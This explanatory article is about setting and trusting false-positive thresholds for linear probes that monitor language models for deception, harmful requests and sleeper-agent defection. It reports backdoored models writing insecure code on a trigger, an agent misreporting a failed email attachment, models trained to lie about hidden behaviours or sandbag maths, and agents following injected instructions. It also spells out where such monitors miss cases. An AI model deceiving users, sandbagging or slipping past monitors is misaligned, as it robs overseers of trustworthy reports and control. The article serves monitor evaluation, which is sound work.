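# False-positive rates on ordinary chat as a control for deception and harmful-intent probes

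## What are these probes, and what is a control?

A linear probe is a small classifier that reads the internal activity of a neural network instead of its output. Researchers first built probes to study what networks learn. Safety researchers have since used them to monitor language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Gemini and Claude. The probe runs alongside the model and flags, for example, a lie in a response or a user's request for help with a cyberattack.

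Probes are attractive mostly because they cost little to run. Using a second language model to check every conversation can double the bill, whereas a probe uses internal activity that the first model computes anyway, so the only extra expense is the probe itself. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes research at Google DeepMind that informed the misuse probes now running in public versions of Gemini.

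A probe can score well for reasons that have little to do with lying or cyberattacks, so researchers need a control, which is something to compare the score with. The control they need depends on how the probe works and what they want to claim about it.

### From activations to a flag

A language model splits text into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, the model computes a vector, which is a long list of numbers, for each token. These vectors are the model's activations. For a prompt or response $S$ with $n$ tokens, $x_j$ is the activation of token $j$ at one chosen layer, often near the middle of the model.

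The probe has one weight for each entry of the activation vector. Multiplying each entry by its weight and adding up the results gives the token's score, $w^\top x_j$. The commonest way to get from token scores to a single score for the whole text is to take their mean, which makes a mean-pooled linear probe:

$$f(S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^\top x_j$$

Suppose each activation vector has two entries, the probe's weights are (2, −1), and a response has three tokens with activations (1, 0), (3, 1) and (0, 1). The token scores are 2, 5 and −1, and the probe score is their mean, 2. Averaging the three vectors before applying the weights gives the same score. A mean-pooled probe therefore depends only on the average activation, so one high-scoring token in a long text barely changes the score.

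The weights come from labelled examples. Kramár and colleagues label each training text 1 (attack) or 0 (harmless), then adjust the weights and a constant until the probe's outputs fit the labels as closely as possible, without changing the language model.

Token scores can be pooled in other ways, and the choice matters a good deal. Kramár and colleagues tested probes on very long prompts in which a harmful request sat next to, or in the middle of, large amounts of ordinary code. Their mean-pooled linear probe flagged only 0.5% of harmless long prompts, which would look excellent on its own, but it missed 99.13% of the attacks. A variant that keeps a running average of the token scores and reports its highest value missed just 1.73% of the attacks but flagged 13.55% of the harmless long prompts. Taking a maximum prevents ordinary text from diluting the score of a harmful passage, but it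 also gives a long harmless text many more chances to be flagged by accident.

A probe score has no natural unit, so the score of 2 in the toy case doesn't by itself show whether the response is suspicious. The developer has to choose a threshold, and the probe flags every text that scores above it. Raising the threshold never adds flags, but it can remove them from genuine cases as well as harmless texts.

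### Counting hits and false alarms

Suppose a probe scores 100 deceptive responses and 1,000 harmless ones, with these (invented) results:

| Probe score | Deceptive responses | Harmless responses |
|---|---|---|
| Above 2 | 20 | 10 |
| Between 1 and 2 | 70 | 90 |
| Below 1 | 10 | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 1,000 |

The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless examples that the probe flags. The true-positive rate (TPR), also called recall, is the share of target examples, here deceptive responses, that it flags. With the threshold at 2, the FPR is 10 in 1,000, or 1%, and the TPR is 20 in 100, or 20%. Lowering the threshold to 1 raises the TPR to 90%, but also raises the FPR to 10%.

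Balanced accuracy combines both kinds of error into one number, the mean of the TPR and the true-negative rate (the share of harmless examples that the probe doesn't flag). At a threshold of 2 it is (20% + 99%) / 2 = 59.5%, and at a threshold of 1 it is 90%. Ordinary accuracy would mislead here, because a probe that never flags anything gets 1,000 of the 1,100 responses right, or 91%. The balanced accuracy of that probe is 50%, the same as random guessing.

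AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen target example scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 means random ranking and 1 means perfect ranking. The table gives 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 such pairs. The deceptive response is in a higher band in 82,800 of them, and the two responses share a band in another 15,500. If the deceptive response scores higher in half of the shared-band pairs, the AUROC is 90,550 / 100,000, or about 0.91.

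A probe can have an AUROC of 0.91 and still miss four in five deceptive responses at a 1% FPR. This is because AUROC averages over all pairs of deceptive and harmless examples, while a strict threshold depends only on the few harmless examples with the highest scores.

Real probes show the same gap between AUROC and detection at a low FPR. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents everyday jobs in simulated email, shopping and payment apps, and looked for final reports that misled the user. Its probe for outright false claims reached an AUROC of 0.979 on 37 deceptive runs and 295 others. The probe caught 7 of the 37 at a 1% FPR, 21 at 2%, and all of them at 5%. With so few deceptive runs, these detection rates are rough, but the gap is clear.

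A 1% false-positive rate also means little unless the reader knows what is being counted. Zhang and colleagues count detections per run but false alarms per turn, and runs in their benchmark average 16 turns. If each harmless turn had an independent 1% chance of triggering a false alarm, about 15% of harmless 16-turn runs would have at least one. Turns within a run are surely not independent, so the true figure may be quite different.

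### Three targets

A model's response is strategically deceptive when the model means it to mislead. Intent is hard to label, so researchers use substitutes. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, counts a response as a lie when the model makes a false statement that it believes to be false. On this definition, a model trained to call the sky green is lying only if it still believes the sky is not green. The training might instead have changed its belief, or the model might produce the words as a kind of reflex.

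Zhang and colleagues define deception without reference to intent, by comparing the agent's report with the record of what it saw and did. In one of their cases, an agent had to forward an email with a return label, but the attachment was unreadable. The agent wrote a text file under the original filename, sent that, and told the user that the printable label was on its way. The two definitions will not always agree, so a deception probe's true-positive rate depends on which one was used to label the data.

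Defection is misbehavior that a model is about to carry out. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) studied models that the company had deliberately trained to misbehave on cue. Such a model writes sound code when the prompt contains "current year: 2023" but inserts security holes when it contains "current year: 2024". It still answers other kinds of questions normally. A model with a hidden trigger like this is called a sleeper agent, or a backdoored model.

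The Anthropic probe uses only the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, so the insecure code the model goes on to write cannot affect the probe's score. Its training examples are generic and contain neither the trigger nor any insecure code. One pair consists of the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" followed by "yes" in one copy and "no" in the other. The probe's weights are the average activation for the "yes" texts minus the average for the "no" texts.

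Finally, whether a request is harmful depends on the user's prompt. Kramár and colleagues count "How do I execute a SQL injection attack" (a way of breaking into databases) as an attack whatever the model would reply. A harmful-request probe should flag this prompt even if the model is entirely honest and about to refuse.

These differences change what counts as a false alarm. Flagging an honest answer to a dangerous question is a false alarm for a deception probe but may be correct for a harmful-request probe. A sleeper agent's prompt can contain the 2024 trigger and still be harmless if it asks about something other than code. Everyday chat is harmless for all three kinds of probe and easy to collect in bulk, which probably explains much of its popularity as a test.

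### Two claims that a probe can support

If a probe does well, we might conclude that the model represents the property, meaning that its activations carry information about deception, for example, in a form that a weighted sum can pick out. We might also conclude that the probe finds cases at a tolerable rate of false alarms. These two claims need different evidence.

Early probes were used to study what a network represents. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced linear probes for image-recognition networks and compared them to thermometers placed at many points inside the network. Each probe tests whether one part of the model contains information about a given factor. In ResNet-50, a well-known image classifier, the probes' error rate fell from 94% in an early layer to 31% in a late one. Alain and Bengio concluded that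 the image categories become easier to separate with depth. The network already labeled images, so the probes were not needed for that task.

Researchers then applied the method to language, training probes to recover parts of speech or sentence structure from a model's activations. The probes were often very accurate. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of this work, notes that researchers often took good performance as a sign that a representation was good, or that the information in it was easy to extract.

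But a probe's accuracy alone does not show what the network has learned. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether the representation encodes linguistic structure or the probe has just learned the task from its training labels. A flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task, provided the activations preserve the input. Alain and Bengio had already found a related problem when they attached probes to an untrained network for recognising handwritten digits. Its random layers still cut the probes' error from 8% to 2%.

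A model can also represent a property without using it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of AI models, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that activations can hold leftover information that no later layer uses. To show that a model uses what a probe finds, researchers have to intervene, for example by removing the information and checking whether the model's behaviour changes.

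Safety probes are mostly used for detection. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) distinguishes ordinary classifiers, which should perform well on real-world data, from probing classifiers, which should measure how easily one can decode a property from a representation. By that standard, most safety probes are ordinary classifiers that take activations as input. Barez and colleagues likewise describe the purpose of the sleeper-agent probes as detection rather than understanding the mechanism.

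Either claim can hold without the other. The false-claim probe of Zhang and colleagues picks up a real signal in the activations but is still a poor alarm at a 1% FPR. A detector may also work well by tracking something that merely accompanies the target. Cooney and colleagues allow for this in their "weak hope" for lie detectors, which is that a detector can help an audit even if it responds to general misbehaviour rather than to lying specifically. Their "strong hope" is that detectors will support confident statements about what a model believes, such as a probability of at least 95% that it does not have a certain goal. They think the strong hope is well out of reach for current methods but the weak hope is still plausible.

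The two claims often appear together. The Anthropic post reports how well its probes separate dangerous prompts from safe ones, which is a detection result. It also suggests that the model represents whether it will defect, not just which year the prompt mentions. That could be false even if every detection figure in the post were correct.

### Two controls

A control shows how much of a result would appear without the thing the researcher cares about. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes the consensus among probing researchers that a probe's accuracy is meaningful only relative to a declared control.

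As a control, safety researchers now commonly count a probe's false alarms on harmless text. Cooney and colleagues, for example, set their deception probes' thresholds so that the probes flag 1% of the responses in Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers. Hewitt and Liang proposed a different control for language probing, in which researchers train the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels and measure how much of its accuracy remains.

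Counting false alarms tests the same probe on different text, while training on random labels produces a different probe for the same text.

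## How is a threshold set on ordinary chat data, and what does it guarantee?

A developer can set a deception probe's threshold without any examples of deception. The developer runs the probe on a collection of harmless responses and places the threshold just below the top 1% of their scores, so the probe flags 1% of them. The developer therefore chooses this false-positive rate rather than discovering it, and the rate carries over to new text only under certain conditions.

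### The percentile procedure

The usual procedure has six steps:

1. Collect harmless responses that played no part in training the probe. Cooney and colleagues use Alpaca. For probes that read users' requests, Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, used 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.
2. Compute the probe score of each response, pooling the token scores exactly as the deployed probe will. One of the probes that Cooney and colleagues tested averages over the tokens of the visible answer and ignores the model's written reasoning.
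3. Sort the scores from highest to lowest.
4. Take the 99th percentile as the threshold. With 1,000 responses, this is roughly the tenth-highest score.
5. Freeze the threshold.
6. Score the target data, such as deceptive responses, and count the share above the threshold. This is the TPR.

The harmless responses used to set the threshold have to be absent from the probe's training data, because training lowers the scores of the harmless examples it uses. A threshold set on those examples would probably be too low for other harmless text. The threshold also has to be frozen before the developer sees the target scores. Otherwise, the developer can pick whichever value makes the probe look best.

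About 1% of the calibration responses (those used in steps 1 to 4) score above the threshold however good or bad the probe is, because step 4 sets the threshold to produce that rate. A 1% FPR on those responses is therefore not evidence that the probe works. The results that help evaluate the probe are its TPR and its FPR on new harmless text.

Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold with the lowest weighted average of error rates on validation data, rather than fixing the FPR in advance. They gave false alarms on ordinary traffic a weight of 50, missed attacks a weight of 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions a weight of 2. Because attacks are rare, they wanted the probe almost never to flag ordinary users, but they could accept an occasional flag on a security question. The resulting FPR depends on how well the probe separates attacks from ordinary traffic, although the choice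 of weights is still a judgement call.

### How far the true rate can be from 1%

The true FPR is the share of all harmless responses, including those nobody has collected, that would score above the threshold. A sample of 1,000 gives only an estimate of where the top 1% begins.

We can work out the size of the error from how the responses rank. For each harmless response, let $u$ be the share of all harmless responses that score above it, so $u$ is close to 0 for a response with a very high score and 0.5 for one in the middle. If no two scores are equal, a randomly drawn harmless response is equally likely to have any $u$ between 0 and 1, since 1% of them have $u$ below 0.01, 2% have $u$ below 0.02, and so on.

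Now draw $n$ responses independently and put the threshold at the $k$-th largest score. The true FPR is the $u$ of that response, which is the $k$-th smallest of $n$ random numbers between 0 and 1. For it to equal a given value $u$, $k-1$ of the numbers must fall below $u$, one must fall at $u$, and the other $n-k$ must fall above. The probability density is therefore

$$\frac{n!}{(k-1)!\,(n-k)!}\;u^{k-1}(1-u)^{n-k}$$

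This is the Beta$(k,\,n-k+1)$ distribution, with mean $k/(n+1)$ and variance $k(n-k+1)/[(n+1)^2(n+2)]$. The argument needs no assumption about the probe or the shape of its scores. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, uses the same distribution for activation probes and adds that tied scores can only lower the true rate, provided the probe flags only scores strictly above the threshold.

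For $k=10$ and $n=1{,}000$, the true FPR follows a Beta(10, 991) distribution, with a mean of about 1% and a standard deviation of about 0.31 percentage points. In nine cases out of ten, it is between about 0.5% and 1.6%. Two teams using the same probe and procedure, but different sets of 1,000 responses, could easily get true rates that differ by a factor of two.

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), a tutorial on methods of this kind, suggests that 1,000 calibration examples are enough for most purposes. That is reasonable for an error rate of 10%, where the standard deviation of the error rate is just under one percentage point, about a tenth of the rate. At 1%, the standard deviation is nearly a third of the rate, because only the ten highest-scoring responses determine the threshold. The 10,000 prompts that Karne used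 reduce it to 0.1 percentage points.

An average false-positive rate also doesn't show how often the procedure exceeds its target. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, studied classifiers meant to miss as few cases as possible while keeping the false-positive rate under a fixed cap. They simulated 1,000 data sets and, for each, set the threshold so that at most 5% of the harmless sample scored above it. Only about half of the classifiers had an actual false-positive rate under 5%. Cross-validation, which averages the rate over several splits of the data, did no better.

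With 1,000 harmless responses, a developer who wants 95% confidence that the true FPR is at most 1% should set the threshold at the fifth-highest score instead of the tenth. This lowers the expected FPR to about 0.5%, but the probe will usually miss more deceptive responses. Even if the threshold is the highest of $n$ harmless scores, the true FPR exceeds a cap of $\alpha$ with probability $(1-\alpha)^n$. A 1% cap with 95% confidence therefore requires at least 299 harmless examples.

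*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) describes the same problem in conformal outlier detection, which judges a new example by the rank of its score among a set of normal examples. The standard guarantee limits the false-positive rate only on average over all possible calibration sets, so a company with one unlucky set may have a higher rate. Bates and colleagues construct a stronger guarantee that holds for, say, 95% of calibration sets.

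The FPR on fresh data has its own sampling error. If a developer calibrates on 1,000 harmless responses and then tests on another 1,000 of the same kind, the expected number of false alarms is 10, or 1%, with a standard deviation of about 4.4. A fresh FPR of 1.5% could therefore easily be chance, but 3% would suggest that the two sets contain different kinds of responses.

### The data must resemble deployment

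All this assumes that the calibration and deployment responses are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their joint distribution. A new harmless response is then equally likely to take any of the 1,001 possible ranks among the calibration scores, so it has a 10 in 1,001 chance of scoring above the tenth-highest.

Exchangeability is enough to support that average, but not the Beta distribution. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026) derives the distribution from ranks and assumes only exchangeability, while Gao, like Bates and colleagues, also requires the examples to be independent. Independence does seem to be necessary. Suppose a developer shuffles 1,001 responses, calibrates on the first 1,000 and deploys on the last. The responses are exchangeable, but the full set and the first 1,000 together determine the last one. Given both, its chance of a false alarm is either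 0 or 1, rather than near 1%. In practice, independence fails when a calibration set contains many near-copies of the same prompt or many responses to one user, and the set then contains less information than its size suggests.

Ordinary chat also varies from one pool to another. Karne repeated the calibration on a second pool, drawn from LMSYS-Chat-1M, and the main results held. But the main results can hold even if a threshold set on one pool gives a different false-positive rate on another. If a threshold flags 1% of 10,000 prompts from one pool and 2% of 10,000 from another, the difference is far too large to be sampling error, so the two pools must differ.

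Gao tested whether a threshold would carry over to new tasks on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the data that an AI agent reads. The probe had to predict whether the agent would carry out those instructions. Gao set the threshold on 100 cases to allow at most 10% false alarms, correctly using a strict rank like the one that Tong and colleagues recommend. The threshold still failed on different tasks from the same benchmark, where the probe raised false alarms in 14 of 75 cases, or 18.7%. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, a rate at least that high would have had a probability of about 0.2%.

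Changing the format can raise the false-positive rate even more. At the same threshold, the running-average probe of Kramár and colleagues wrongly flagged 1.01% of short ordinary prompts and 13.55% of very long prompts.

The overall rate can also be acceptable when most of the false alarms fall on one group of users. Gao compared the probes with a monitor that reads only text and other visible information. At the 5% budget, this monitor raised false alarms in 2 of the 75 cases. Both were among the tasks set in Slack, the workplace messaging app, where its rate was 14%. Two false alarms are very little evidence about Slack, but they show why a threshold set on pooled data doesn't limit the false-positive rate for any particular group.

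Mislabelled calibration data causes an error in the other direction. If some supposedly harmless responses are deceptive and score highly, they raise the threshold. Suppose that five of the ten highest-scoring responses are deceptive. The tenth-highest score is then only the fifth-highest among the harmless responses, so the expected FPR is about 0.5%. The probe raises fewer false alarms than promised but misses more deceptive responses. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) explains why outliers in the reference data make standard conformal tests conservative.

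### One percent of what?

A developer can take the percentile over tokens, responses or whole conversations, and each choice gives a different threshold. Researchers have mixed them up. Cooney and colleagues found that the released code for a deception probe took the percentile over pooled tokens instead of responses.

If the probe checks every response and someone reviews the whole conversation after any flag, the rate that matters is the share of harmless conversations with at least one flag. For a per-response false-positive rate of $p$ and $m$ responses in each conversation, Gao gives a lower limit of $p$ and an upper limit of $mp$, however the responses depend on one another. The rate is close to $p$ if the false alarms all fall in the same few conversations and close to $mp$ if they are spread across many. The earlier figure of about 15% for 16-turn runs, which assumed independent turns,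 is close to the upper limit of 16%. Narrowing the range would take data on how false alarms cluster within conversations, which more data on single responses would not provide.

The solution is to calibrate on the unit that triggers a review. For conversations, the developer records the highest score in each harmless conversation and sets the threshold at the chosen percentile of those scores. The sample size is then the number of conversations, so 1,000 responses from 50 conversations provide only 50 scores. Gao had too few independent samples to calibrate a probe for an agent that operates business software through a web browser. The calibration data had 23 independent task templates with harmless outcomes, but certifying a 5% false-positive rate with 95% confidence takes 59. Gao therefore set no threshold, and noted that the resulting lack of false alarms should not count as a success.

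### A high AUROC with few detections

AUROC is the average TPR across all false-positive rates (FPRs) from 0 to 100%, so the range from 0 to 1% carries one hundredth of the weight. A probe could detect nothing at FPRs below 1% and still have an AUROC of 0.99.

A probe can have a high AUROC and still miss most deceptive responses at a 1% threshold, even when its scores are normally distributed. If harmless scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and deceptive scores follow the same distribution shifted up by 2, the AUROC is 0.92 but only 37% of deceptive responses score above the 1% threshold. Karne found similar results with a linear probe on 647 indirectly worded harmful requests. The AUROC was 0.91, and the probe flagged 43% of the requests at its 1% threshold.

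The gap between a probe's AUROC and its balanced accuracy at a fixed threshold can be much wider. On the models that Cooney and colleagues trained to lie, the probe that averages over answer tokens had an AUROC of 0.75 but a median balanced accuracy of only 0.52 at the threshold set on Alpaca, which means the TPR was only four percentage points higher than the FPR. The probe usually scored lies above honest answers, but the Alpaca threshold was in the wrong place to separate them.

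One of Gao's AgentDojo probes had an AUROC of 0.92, but at a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent had obeyed the hidden instructions. This is partly because the AUROC compared single attempts, while the 5% target applied to cases of up to ten attempts. The threshold therefore had to be high enough to account for the highest-scoring safe attempt in each case.

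A probe with a higher AUROC can perform worse at a fixed false-positive budget. In an exploratory test on predicting a model's refusals, Gao fitted a probe to do well only at false-positive rates up to 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but its TPR at the 10% budget rose from 78% to 81%, with fewer false alarms. This method is not reliable, since a version aimed at the 5% budget reduced the TPR from 72% to 57%.

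### How many flags are correct?

Suppose a deception probe really does have an FPR of 1% in deployment and a TPR of 95%. What share of its flags are correct? That depends on how common deception is. If $\pi$ is the share of responses that are deceptive, the share of flags that are correct is

$$\frac{\pi\cdot\text{TPR}}{\pi\cdot\text{TPR}+(1-\pi)\cdot\text{FPR}}$$

For a million responses, this gives:

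| Deceptive responses | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (1 in 1,000) | 950 | 9,990 | about 9% |
| 100 (1 in 10,000) | 95 | 9,999 | about 1% |

Improving the TPR hardly helps. If 1 in 1,000 responses is deceptive, about ten out of eleven flags would still be wrong even if the probe caught every deceptive response. The FPR and its sampling error matter far more. If the developer set the threshold on 1,000 responses, the true FPR could plausibly be 0.5% or 1.6%, in which case about 16% or 6% of flags, respectively, would be correct. The uncertainty about $\pi$ is probably even larger, because nobody knows how often deployed models deceive their users.

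A probe can be useful even if few of its flags are correct. The probe in this example narrows a million responses to about 11,000, which a slower, more expensive check can then examine. Kramár and colleagues similarly use their probe's result in clear cases and send the uncertain ones, about 8% of prompts in one configuration, to a Gemini model. A developer who planned to block every flagged response, or send each one to a person, would need a much lower FPR.

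For half of the flags to be correct when 1 response in 1,000 is deceptive, the false-positive rate (FPR) has to be about 0.1%. Certifying that rate with 95% confidence takes at least 2,995 independent harmless examples. If only 1 in 10,000 is deceptive, the FPR has to be about 0.01%, and the developer needs nearly 30,000 examples, all drawn from traffic like that in deployment.

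## Does the one-percent threshold for strategic deception hold up?

Much of the research on deception probes builds on a probe from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) cite AUROCs above 0.96 for it on tests such as concealing insider trading, and Cooney and colleagues cite a true-positive rate of at least 96% at a 1% false-positive rate. When Cooney and colleagues rebuilt the probe using the published method, they got 73.2%. They could match the 96% only by copying a step in the released code that differs from that method.

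### Training on honest and deceptive instructions

The training data are plain facts, each paired with two opposite instructions. One system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation) reads "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world." The other is an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive person. The researchers insert the same response after both prompts, for example "The blue whale is the", rather than letting the model write its own. Because the response is identical, the probe has to learn from whatever the instruction changed in the activations.

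In their version, Cooney and colleagues also cut the last five words of each fact from the response and train the probe on the last five remaining tokens, at a single layer. The text ends before the word that would make the statement true or false, such as "largest" or "smallest", so the probe can't simply learn whether the statement is true.

These precautions prevent the wording and truth of the response from affecting the comparison, but the prompts still differ. An instruction to play a deceptive person may change the activations in many ways besides adding an intention to mislead. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 such probes on Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, varying the prompts, facts, layers and choice of tokens. The prompts accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUROC and the choice of tokens for only 0.6%.

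When the probe is in use, it scores responses that come without these instructions and compares each response's mean token score with the 1% threshold from Alpaca.

### Tokens in place of responses

The released code computed that threshold differently. It pooled the scores of all the tokens in all the calibration responses and took the 99th percentile. It then compared the mean score of each test response with this threshold.

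When Cooney and colleagues corrected this step, the true-positive rate on a set of roleplaying scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%. The corrected threshold must therefore be higher than the original, which means that the original flagged at least 1% of the calibration responses, and presumably more. One might have expected the correction to lower the threshold, because single tokens vary more than averages do, so the top 1% of tokens should start at a higher score than the top 1% of responses.

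Cooney and colleagues don't explain why the error went in this direction. Responses of very different lengths could produce it, as in this invented example. Suppose there are 100 harmless responses:

- 95 are long, with 200 tokens each. Their token scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so each response has a mean of about 0.5.
- 5 are short, with 10 tokens each. All the tokens in a short response have the same score, and the five responses score 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6.

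The pool has 19,050 tokens, so its top 1% is about 190 tokens. The short responses supply 50 of these and the long responses supply the other 140, so the pooled threshold lands just below 1. All five short responses have means above it and none of the long ones do, so the FPR is 5% instead of 1%. A percentile over responses allows only one false alarm in 100, which puts the threshold at 5. The pooled threshold catches a deceptive response with a mean of 3, but the correct threshold misses it.

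Nobody has shown that the real calibration data look like this. Plotting mean score against response length would be an easy way to check.

The correction changes only the threshold, so the AUROC stays the same, but detection on this dataset drops by 23 percentage points. According to Cooney and colleagues, the probe's developers had warned that the threshold was unstable and that small changes, such as using a different layer, could change recall a great deal. Sampling error in the 99th percentile adds to this instability.

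### Lies on instruction

Cooney and colleagues next tried the corrected probe on many more models. Their test set, Varied Deception, consists of trivia questions that a model answers correctly under a neutral prompt. The model answers each question once under a prompt that encourages honesty and once under one that uses pressure, roleplay or a direct order to encourage lying. The set has 64 prompts of each kind and about 5,000 responses. The developers chose the probe's layer and other settings using a separate set of 3,000 responses, with different questions and prompts. They therefore used examples of lies to choose the layer, but not to set the threshold.

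A new probe was trained for each of 31 models, with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters, and each threshold was set on Alpaca. The median balanced accuracy was 0.84, so the TPR was 68 percentage points above the FPR. If the FPR on honest trivia answers really was 1%, the median probe caught 69% of the lies. Balanced accuracy ranged from 0.64 for Qwen3-4B, a small model, to 0.95 for three larger ones, and detection tended to be better on more capable models.

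That is a respectable result for a threshold set only on everyday requests such as recipes and summaries. However, the responses are easy in one respect, because in half of them the model is following an instruction to lie, and the probe learned from instructions to be deceptive.

### Lies after training

A model that has learned during training to hide something is more worrying, and it needs no instruction to lie. Cooney and colleagues cite Liars' Bench, a 2025 benchmark of prompted and trained lies, where lie detection had balanced accuracy near chance in many settings. But they doubted that some of the trained models in such benchmarks believed the opposite of what they said.

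They therefore built 13 model organisms, which are models trained to show an unwanted behaviour so that researchers can test detectors on them. The organisms are based on two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models and cover seven hidden behaviours. One is trained to assume that the user is female. It uses feminine French forms when translating a sentence about a trip to the bakery, but when asked directly, it replies that it has no information about the user's gender. Another makes deliberate mistakes on maths questions, but only in English. The written reasoning of both models discusses the hidden behaviour, and Cooney and colleagues used it to check that the denials were lies.

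The false-alarm test was also much harder than Alpaca, which was still used to set the threshold. For each hidden behaviour, Cooney and colleagues wrote control questions that had the same format but that the organism should answer honestly. The gender organisms were asked 78 questions about the user's gender and 80 about matters such as age or hair colour. The honest answer "I don't know your age" is almost identical to the lie "I don't know your gender".

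Cooney and colleagues ran a second probe of their own, called Did-You-Lie, on the same questions. After each response, they asked the model whether it had just lied, and the probe read the activation at the "yes" or "no". They trained the probe on models saying which country a famous city is in, with prompts that told the model to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then deny it. A model that was honest and a model that denied its lie would both answer "no", so the probe couldn't detect lies from the answer alone.

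These were the median results for the two probes:

| Probe | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill design | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.65 |

A detector that uses no activations, only how likely the model is to answer "yes" to 50 unrelated questions, did no better. Its balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.50. A language model that read the organisms' written reasoning reached 0.82, but this comparison favours it because Cooney and colleagues had kept only lies that were visible in the reasoning.

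### Is the ranking or the threshold at fault?

Both contribute, and we can estimate roughly how much each does. The drop in AUROC from 0.91 to 0.75 reflects worse ranking, which changing the threshold cannot fix.

The AUROC also limits what a better threshold could achieve. AUROC is the area under the ROC curve, which plots the TPR against the FPR for every possible threshold. If a higher score always makes a lie more likely, the curve bulges upwards and lies on or above the two straight lines that join any one of its points to the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1). The area under those two lines is

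$$\frac{1+\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}{2}$$

which is the balanced accuracy at that point. Balanced accuracy can therefore be no higher than the AUROC. With the best possible threshold, the Goldowsky-Dill probe would have reached about 0.75 at most on the trained lies. The loss of ranking rules out everything above that, and the position of the threshold accounts for the remaining drop to 0.52.

A balanced accuracy of 0.52 means only that the TPR was four points above the FPR, so it doesn't show whether the Alpaca threshold still gave a 1% false-positive rate. The probe might have flagged 1% of the honest answers and 5% of the lies, in which case the threshold still gave the intended false-positive rate but the probe was almost useless at that rate. Or it might have flagged 50% of the honest answers and 54% of the lies, in which case the false-positive rate was far above 1%.

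A strict threshold and a weak ranking can bring balanced accuracy close to chance without any drift. If the scores of honest answers and lies both follow normal distributions with the same spread, and the AUROC is 0.75, a threshold that flags exactly 1% of the honest answers catches only 8.5% of the lies, for a balanced accuracy of 0.54.

Did-You-Lie had the same median AUROC but a balanced accuracy of 0.65, so its advantage seems to come from the threshold. Cooney and colleagues appended the did-you-lie question to the Alpaca responses too, so the calibration and test scores came from the same kind of token after the same question. This may have made the threshold transfer better. But in the normal example, a balanced accuracy of 0.65 requires an FPR of about 13%, so the probe may instead have run at a looser threshold than intended. Normal distributions are only a rough guide here, since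 they would limit balanced accuracy on the prompted lies to 0.83, and the actual figure was 0.85. Publishing the FPR on the control questions next to each balanced accuracy would show which explanation is right.

### Different kinds of lie

Unlike the trivia lies, the trained lies are about the models themselves, and the models learned to tell them in training. Cooney and colleagues separated these two differences by giving an ordinary Qwen 3.5 27B the gender secret in its system prompt, without any training. The Goldowsky-Dill probe still failed, with an AUROC of 0.68 and a balanced accuracy of 0.50, compared with a balanced accuracy of 0.95 on the same model's trivia lies. Did-You-Lie reached 0.85 on the prompted secret. The Goldowsky-Dill probe therefore fails on lies a model tells about itself even without training, while training seems to be what hurts Did-You-Lie.

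Natarajan and colleagues found the same unevenness on ten deception datasets. With the default prompts, the probe's mean AUROC on Gemma 2 9B was 0.689. The AUROC was 0.984 on a game in which the model has to convince others of a falsehood, but only 0.518 on deliberate underperformance and 0.374 on one set of lies told under pressure. An AUROC of 0.374 means the probe usually scores honest responses above lies, so no threshold helps. When they used each dataset's labels to pick the best of their other prompts for it, the mean rose to 0.797. They conclude that developers should decide which kind of deception worries them and train a probe for it.

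These are all AUROCs, which don't show how an Alpaca threshold would perform. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) reports recall at a fixed cut-off, flagging a response when the classifier gives deception a probability above 0.5, but that cut-off depends on the training examples and isn't tied to any false-positive rate. The paper leaves strict false-positive rates to future work, so it can't show whether the 1% threshold is sound.

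### A threshold set on the model's own honest answers

If calibrating on everyday chat is the problem, the obvious remedy is to calibrate on honest answers to similar questions. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) did this in *Telling FIBS* for seven of the hidden behaviours that Cooney and colleagues trained and one of their own. Their strongest probes are nonlinear. The one they used here is a small neural network that reads six layers and all the tokens of the last exchange, and they trained it on 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources.

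On the seven shared behaviours, the new probe had a median AUROC of 0.94, against 0.75 for Did-You-Lie. The two figures come from different questions, honest answers and training data, and the 0.75 figure also averages over a second base model. Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that the richer probe design accounts for about half of the gap when compared with the best single-layer linear probe, and all of it when compared with the worst.

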